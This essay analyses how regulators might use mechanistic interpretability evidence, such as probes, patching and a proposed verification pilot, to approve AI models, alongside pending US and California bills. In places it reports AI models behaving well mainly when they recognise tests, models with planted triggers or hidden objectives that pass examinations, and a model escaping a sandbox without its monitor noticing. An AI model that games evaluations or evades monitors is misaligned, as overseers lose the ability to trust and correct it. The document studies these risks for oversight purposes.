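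In Anthropic's defence, it reported that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, an awkward finding that a company interested only in sales could have left out. The card also gives the exact wording of the prompts behind four of the directions, which would help an outsider with access repeat the work. Still, Anthropic promotes interpretability as something it does better than its rivals, so even an unflattering finding can help its reputation. Readers also can't know whether researchers ran other analyses that aren't in the card.

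Developers can reply that hardly anyone else would do this work if they didn't. They have the weights, the computing power, the earlier snapshots and the staff who know how the model was trained. Outsiders seldom have any of these. The three researchers who went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in couldn't query the main model involved. If all mechanistic evidence had to come from outsiders, there would be very little of it for now.

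That is a good reason for developers to keep publishing such evidence, but a weaker reason for a government to rely on it unchecked. Developers could allow some checks without handing over the weights. The amplification method, for instance, needs only the next-word scores from two models, so an outside evaluator could run it if the developer supplied those scores. To check the steering results, an evaluator could choose new directions and scenarios and watch Anthropic's staff run the experiment. Anthropic has already offered to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators before major releases, though it describes that work as testing capabilities and safeguards.

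## How could a regulator use mechanistic evidence in an approval decision?

A regulator can already use mechanistic evidence to decide what to test next. It could also count such evidence towards a wider argument that a product is safe, if someone has measured how often the method is wrong. Current methods can't support a rule that refuses every product that fails an examination of its internals. Seth and Sankarapu have proposed a pilot that would help establish what the methods can do, but it is untested.

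### From a lead to a condition of approval

If activation patching suggests that a foreign surname pushes the housing assistant towards refusal, an examiner can treat this as a lead, run several hundred pairs of applications that differ only in the surname, and judge the assistant on those results. A false lead wastes only an afternoon, so the method doesn't have to be very accurate, and it matters little if a second examiner finds a different circuit. Knowing which enzyme breaks down a drug similarly helps a company choose its trials. But the examiner can't count a lack of leads in the product's favour, because a rough method may have missed the problem.

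Mechanistic evidence carries more weight in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The vendor of the housing assistant might claim that families with foreign surnames won't unfairly lose support as long as a caseworker makes every final decision. It could support this by showing that refusal rates barely change with the surname and that caseworkers overturned most wrong refusals in a trial. It could add that altering the assistant's internal representation of the surname has little effect on its answers.

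The regulator would need to know how often that last kind of finding is wrong and what assumptions it depends on. It should also check whether the case for approval holds without the finding. If it does, the finding is useful additional support. Otherwise, approval depends on the finding, and the regulator should hold it to the same standard as a condition of approval.

A search for hidden objectives would have to be highly reliable before a regulator could refuse every model that failed it, because a false alarm could keep a sound product off the market and a miss could lead to official certification of a dangerous one. Two examiners would have to reach the same verdict, which is why Mahale's filing rule for circuits requires agreement among most of the defensible analyses. The regulator would also need error rates from models like the one under review, and a method that still works when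 vendors know it will be used.

A regulator could require vendors, as a condition of approval, to let examiners run an agreed set of mechanistic analyses, but no score would automatically block a product. This would give regulators the track record they need to judge whether a stricter rule makes sense.

### A pilot for checking developers' claims

Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, from May 2026, takes a similar approach but is voluntary. It would add mechanistic evidence to the tests that METR and the UK's AI Security Institute already run. The table lists its six elements and a weakness in each.

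| Element | What the pilot requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The developer claims that the model reliably does something in a stated context, and an examiner can check this on examples that the examiner controls | It excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective |
| Evidence | A probe, activation patching, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training | All three could depend on the same misleading examples |
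| Thresholds | Fixed in advance, including a probe AUROC of at least 0.95 | The comparison passes if there is any positive change, however small |
| Reproduction | An independent examiner repeats the analyses in a secure enclave | The examiner follows the developer's code |
| Compute limit | Fixed in advance, for example at one day on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI | It could rule out repeating an analysis in many different ways |
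| Publication | The examiner reports whether the results reproduced fully, partly or not at all | Details could help an attacker |

One of Seth and Sankarapu's examples is a model that refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer would supply ordinary refusal rates and a probe that recognises such requests from the model's activations. The developer would also use patching to identify components that the refusals depend on, and compare the model with its earlier version to show that the probe's direction, or the circuit, emerged during safety training.

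This evidence could show that the model does more than react to a few alarming words, which would be a reason to expect it to refuse requests with new wording. But a model with a planted trigger could pass the examination by refusing every request until the trigger appeared. The pilot therefore doesn't solve the problem that motivates it, which is how to show that a model has no hidden objective. It only accepts claims that an examiner can settle with a set of examples.

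An advantage of these thresholds is that the developer can't negotiate them down. An examiner or an independent body sets minimum values, and a contract can only make them stricter. One threshold requires that disabling the components identified by patching reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations. Another requires an AUROC of at least 0.95, but that value is based on results for deception probes, and there is no obvious reason it should suit a probe for weapons requests.

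If a probe's outputs for the two kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that just reaches the minimum score of 0.95 catches only about half of the relevant prompts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

Any published threshold gives developers a target. A developer could train a model to produce a signal that is easy for a probe to read but has little to do with how the model behaves in use. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this and hope that three lines of evidence will be harder to fake than one. The examiner could also keep the test examples secret and write new ones for each examination.

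### Protecting secrets during an examination

Developers object to inspection mainly because it could expose their weights. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's operator. It can produce a signed record of which code ran. The weights and training data would stay inside the enclave while the examiner received the results.

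Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible today for probes and limited patching on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Current enclaves can't securely run models with more than about 400 billion parameters without prohibitive overhead. Comparing a model with its earlier version is also difficult because developers may not want to share a model from before safety training. Much of the pilot is therefore not yet practical for the largest commercial models. A regulator could start with an open-weight model whose developer has released both versions, because it could test them without an enclave.

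An enclave doesn't protect the findings. If a published report names the components that produce refusals, anyone with the weights can use it to disable those components. The regulator could publish the scores and the verdict but keep the components' locations confidential. Seth and Sankarapu don't specify rules for publication.

Because the examiner runs the developer's code, a successful reproduction mostly shows that the developer reported its results honestly. It is much weaker evidence that another examiner, starting from scratch, would have found the same thing. The examiner should at least rebuild the probe with different wordings, since Noël found that wording alone could reverse a conclusion. The compute limit, which prevents examiners from continuing to run analyses until one fails, should still allow this.

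### Who is proposing it

Seth and Sankarapu work at Lexsi Labs, which has a commercial interest in interpretability. Lexsi, formerly AryaXAI Alignment Labs, is a research lab of the technology company Aurionpro, which lists AryaXAI among its AI offerings. In *AryaXAI Is The Most Critical Value-Add To ML Stack For Enterprises*, Ranjan interviews a co-founder of Arya.ai about AryaXAI, a tool for explaining and monitoring AI models that Arya.ai markets to financial firms. Rules that required more interpretability evidence could bring customers to the group.

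*Interpretability as Alignment*, an earlier Lexsi paper, was much more ambitious than the pilot. It suggested that insurers could assess the robustness of a model's safety-critical circuits, and that buyers could require circuit-level traceability in their contracts. If the pilot can't make mechanistic evidence reproducible, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to ask developers for narrower claims instead of accepting weak evidence.

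They would also change their minds if, within two or three years, ordinary evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release, or if probes, patching and before-and-after comparisons proved no better than good behavioural tests at telling a sound model from a cleverly misaligned one. These are fair tests of the idea, but a company with nothing to sell should run the pilot.

### What a clean result is worth

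Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. It has a detector that catches 95 percent of such models and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have a hidden objective, and the detector would miss five of them. It would also pass 891 of the 900 sound models. The chance that a model has a hidden objective after a clean result is therefore:

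5 ÷ (5 + 891) ≈ 0.6 percent

The table shows how this changes if the detector is worse or hidden objectives are rarer.

| Chance beforehand | Share of such models caught | Chance after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.05% | 49% |

The share of cases a detector catches could easily drop from 95 to 50 percent on a new kind of model. AISI's *Interpretability*, a research agenda on the UK institute's website, treats it as an open problem how to argue that a lie-detection technique developed on today's models will work on future ones. A clean result from the weaker detector still cuts the risk roughly in half, but few regulators would want to certify a model as free of hidden objectives if there were a 5 percent chance they were wrong.

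Alarms are less reliable when hidden objectives are rare, as they were when deceptive answers were rare. In the last row of the table, about half of the flagged models are sound, so a regulator should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

Nobody can measure the starting chance of 10 percent, but the regulator doesn't need to know it exactly. A regulator that would accept a 1 percent chance after a clean result could rely on the better detector for any starting chance up to about 17 percent, but on the weaker one only up to about 2 percent. Officials who disagree about the starting chance may therefore agree on the decision.

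### Answers are not models

The detector in this example has about the same error rates as the published deception probes. But those rates are for individual answers, and the regulator has to decide about a whole model. The example assumes that the same rates apply to whole models, which is probably a poor assumption.

Suppose the regulator runs such a probe on 1,000 answers from each model. A completely honest model would get about ten flags by chance, so the regulator might fail only models with more than 20. A model that deceived people in 50 of the answers would get about 57 flags and almost certainly fail. A model that deceived them only once would get about 11 and almost certainly pass. The probe would also have nothing to detect in a model that behaved honestly throughout the examination, even if it deceived people afterward.

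To measure a rate per model, researchers must build many models, plant hidden objectives in some of them and count how many the detector finds. TrojAI did this with triggers. Seth and Sankarapu cite AuditBench, a newer benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, as a sign of progress on auditing methods.

Measuring a detector's success rate precisely requires testing it on many models. If a detector caught 38 of 40 planted objectives, its true rate could plausibly be between about 83 and 99 percent. In the example with a 10 percent starting chance, a clean result would then leave a risk of between 0.1 and 2 percent. Even that range assumes that planted objectives resemble those that might arise by accident.

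Combining methods helps only if they miss different models. Suppose a model has a 10 percent risk of having a hidden objective, and two detectors that each catch half of such models both give a clean result. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the risk falls to 2.8 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, the risk falls only to 5.3 percent, the same as with one detector. Seth and Sankarapu's three lines of evidence could easily share mistakes if the developer builds them all from the same prompts.

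Readers of an approval file may trust a figure such as 0.6 percent more than they should, especially officials who can't check how an examiner arrived at it. Seth and Sankarapu warn that people may stop distinguishing between "the probe reproduced" and "the property is verified". An examiner could reduce this risk by reporting the 0.6 and 5.3 percent figures together and naming the kinds of model on which nobody has tried the detector.

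### Making findings useful to a regulator

The pilot would produce scores for specialists. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, sets out eight requirements for a fuller audit that covers the whole process. Experts in the field where the model will work, such as doctors, define the safety properties. Technical auditors find the relevant circuits, validate them, and translate their explanations into the experts' terms, with an estimate of coverage. Finally, they verify that any corrections last and check for side effects.

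According to the paper, current methods fail two critical requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating findings faithfully with a measure of coverage. Coverage presumably means how much of the relevant behaviour an explanation accounts for. An explanation of 80 percent of a model's refusals could be perfectly accurate and still leave out the cases that worry a regulator.

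The pilot partly avoids both problems. A probe doesn't require anyone to find a circuit, although the patching step still has to locate the components that matter. The examiner reports an AUROC instead of an explanation in medical or legal terms. This makes the pilot more practical, but a medical regulator would still have to work out what the score meant for patients.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out eight research questions that cover similar ground and shows why translation is hard. Suppose a component in a medical model responds strongly to a 72-year-old patient. It might detect age or risk factors in general. An auditor can check by testing the model on a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few. If the auditor wrongly labels the component an age detector and the developer removes it to prevent age discrimination,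 the model may lose the ability to recognise patients for whom surgery is dangerous.

Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps experts catch the model's mistakes without making them reject correct answers. A regulator could adopt this test because it measures whether the explanation improves decisions, rather than whether people like it. The experiments on trust described earlier found that how much people like an explanation often doesn't match how much it improves their decisions.

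Another of Barez's examples shows why corrections need their own tests. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. An analysis of its activations finds that it gave too little weight to the flight, and the proposed fix steers it towards diagnosing jet lag. But long flights raise the risk of blood clots, and a clot in the lung can cause both symptoms, so the fix could work as intended and still make the model more dangerous.

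Barez also wants experts' corrections to change the model permanently, so that it improves with use. Each correction would make the product slightly different from the one the regulator approved, so the regulator would have to decide in advance which changes require a new examination. Barez describes a research plan rather than a finished system, so there is time to work this out.

### The case for tests and limits on use

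A regulator could also approve a product on behavioural evidence, without examining the model's internals, and restrict what the product may do. Where tests can't show whether a claim is true, limits on use can sometimes make the answer less important.

Suppose the welfare office worries that its fraud model will clear any application containing a certain phrase. It could have staff thoroughly check a random 2 percent of the applications that the model clears. If an attacker used the phrase in 100 applications, there would be an 87 percent chance that staff checked at least one of them. The office wouldn't need access to the weights, and the checks would work just as well if the vendor replaced the model.

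This approach is also easier on small firms. A company that builds on another developer's model may be unable to record or alter the model's activations, so a general requirement for mechanistic evidence could leave government work to a few large vendors. A day of computing on one chip costs little, but specialists who can run and defend the analysis are expensive. The regulator could require the original developer to provide the evidence instead, but the developer's findings might no longer hold if the smaller company trains the model further.

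Supporters of AI control apply the same idea to advanced models. Seth and Sankarapu discuss a safety case sketched by Korbak and colleagues, who argue that the rules and safeguards around a model can bound the risk even if the model is misaligned. A regulator that accepted such a case could make its decision without determining whether the model has hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu reply that this works only while the safeguards hold. In AISI's weakest sandbox, a recent model often escaped without its monitor detecting it. Seth and Sankarapu also argue that testing works well for aircraft and medical devices partly because engineers understand how those products fail, and because physics or chemistry limits what they can do. Advanced AI doesn't yet have such well-understood limits.

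Limits also work better for some harms than for others. If the attacker used the phrase in only ten applications, the chance that staff would check any of them falls to 18 percent. The office can tolerate that, because ten fraudulent payments are a small loss that it may later recover. Random checks are much less useful against a model that could cause irreversible harm with a single action. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards around it, so an examination before release may be the last chance to find a problem.

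For most products that a welfare office or a bank would buy, tests and limits on use seem a better basis for approval than examining the model's internals. The argument for examining internals is strongest for a small number of advanced models, which are also the hardest to examine.

### Would pending laws give examiners access?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of them law, for regulating advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

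| Proposal | Who would examine models | Basis for blocking a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

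Hashim and colleagues don't mention a right to examine weights or activations under any of them. The SAFE AI Act comes closest in practice, because its evaluators would work inside the companies, where the weights are, and test models even before internal use. A company could supervise their work without sending anything outside. But a right to test a model may not include a right to alter its activations or to see the version from before safety training, and an examiner would need both to carry out the whole pilot.

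The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. A regulator could use those powers without any mechanistic evidence, so the bill supports the argument for limits at least as well as the argument for examining models' internals. The bill is a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

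Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, has argued for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The bill would have to specify whether these monitors get the same access as the company's own researchers or only documents and a chat interface.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, based duties on a developer's size and included independent audits. Basing duties on size would partly answer the objection about small firms. The original version also aimed to replace differing state rules with national standards, whereas the revised one would leave stronger state laws in place.

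California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Developers notify the state of serious incidents and publish reports on how they assess catastrophic risks, but Seth and Sankarapu note that the law requires no outside audit before a model's launch. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 1047 is the only one of the 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments in Seth and Sankarapu's inventory that they classify as assuming white-box access. They checked only four of the 21 against the original texts, and SB 1047 wasn't one of those.

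Evidence from inside a model might matter under state law after release. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares an earlier federal draft with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It indicates that, under the state laws, a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls counts as a critical safety incident in some cases. The federal draft left out such incidents. A probe could help a developer recognise one, although the model's actions would usually be stronger evidence.

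In December 2026, California lawmakers proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Congress could override such a law with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft that would, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

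Developers may face outside auditors before any of these bills passes. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told developers of advanced models to hire external safety auditors by December 31. A company that picks and pays its auditor will probably also have a large say in what the auditor can see. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other organisations argued that voluntary transparency commitments extend only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

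Even a clear legal right to examine activations would be of little use to an agency without the staff to exercise it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed federal check before release would have real force only if CAISI had enough people and tools to keep up with every new model. It adds that, with only about five leading developers, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently itself than by building up a private industry of assessors. A single government team would have another advantage with mechanistic evidence, because it could try the same detectors on every developer's models and learn how often they fail on a new model.
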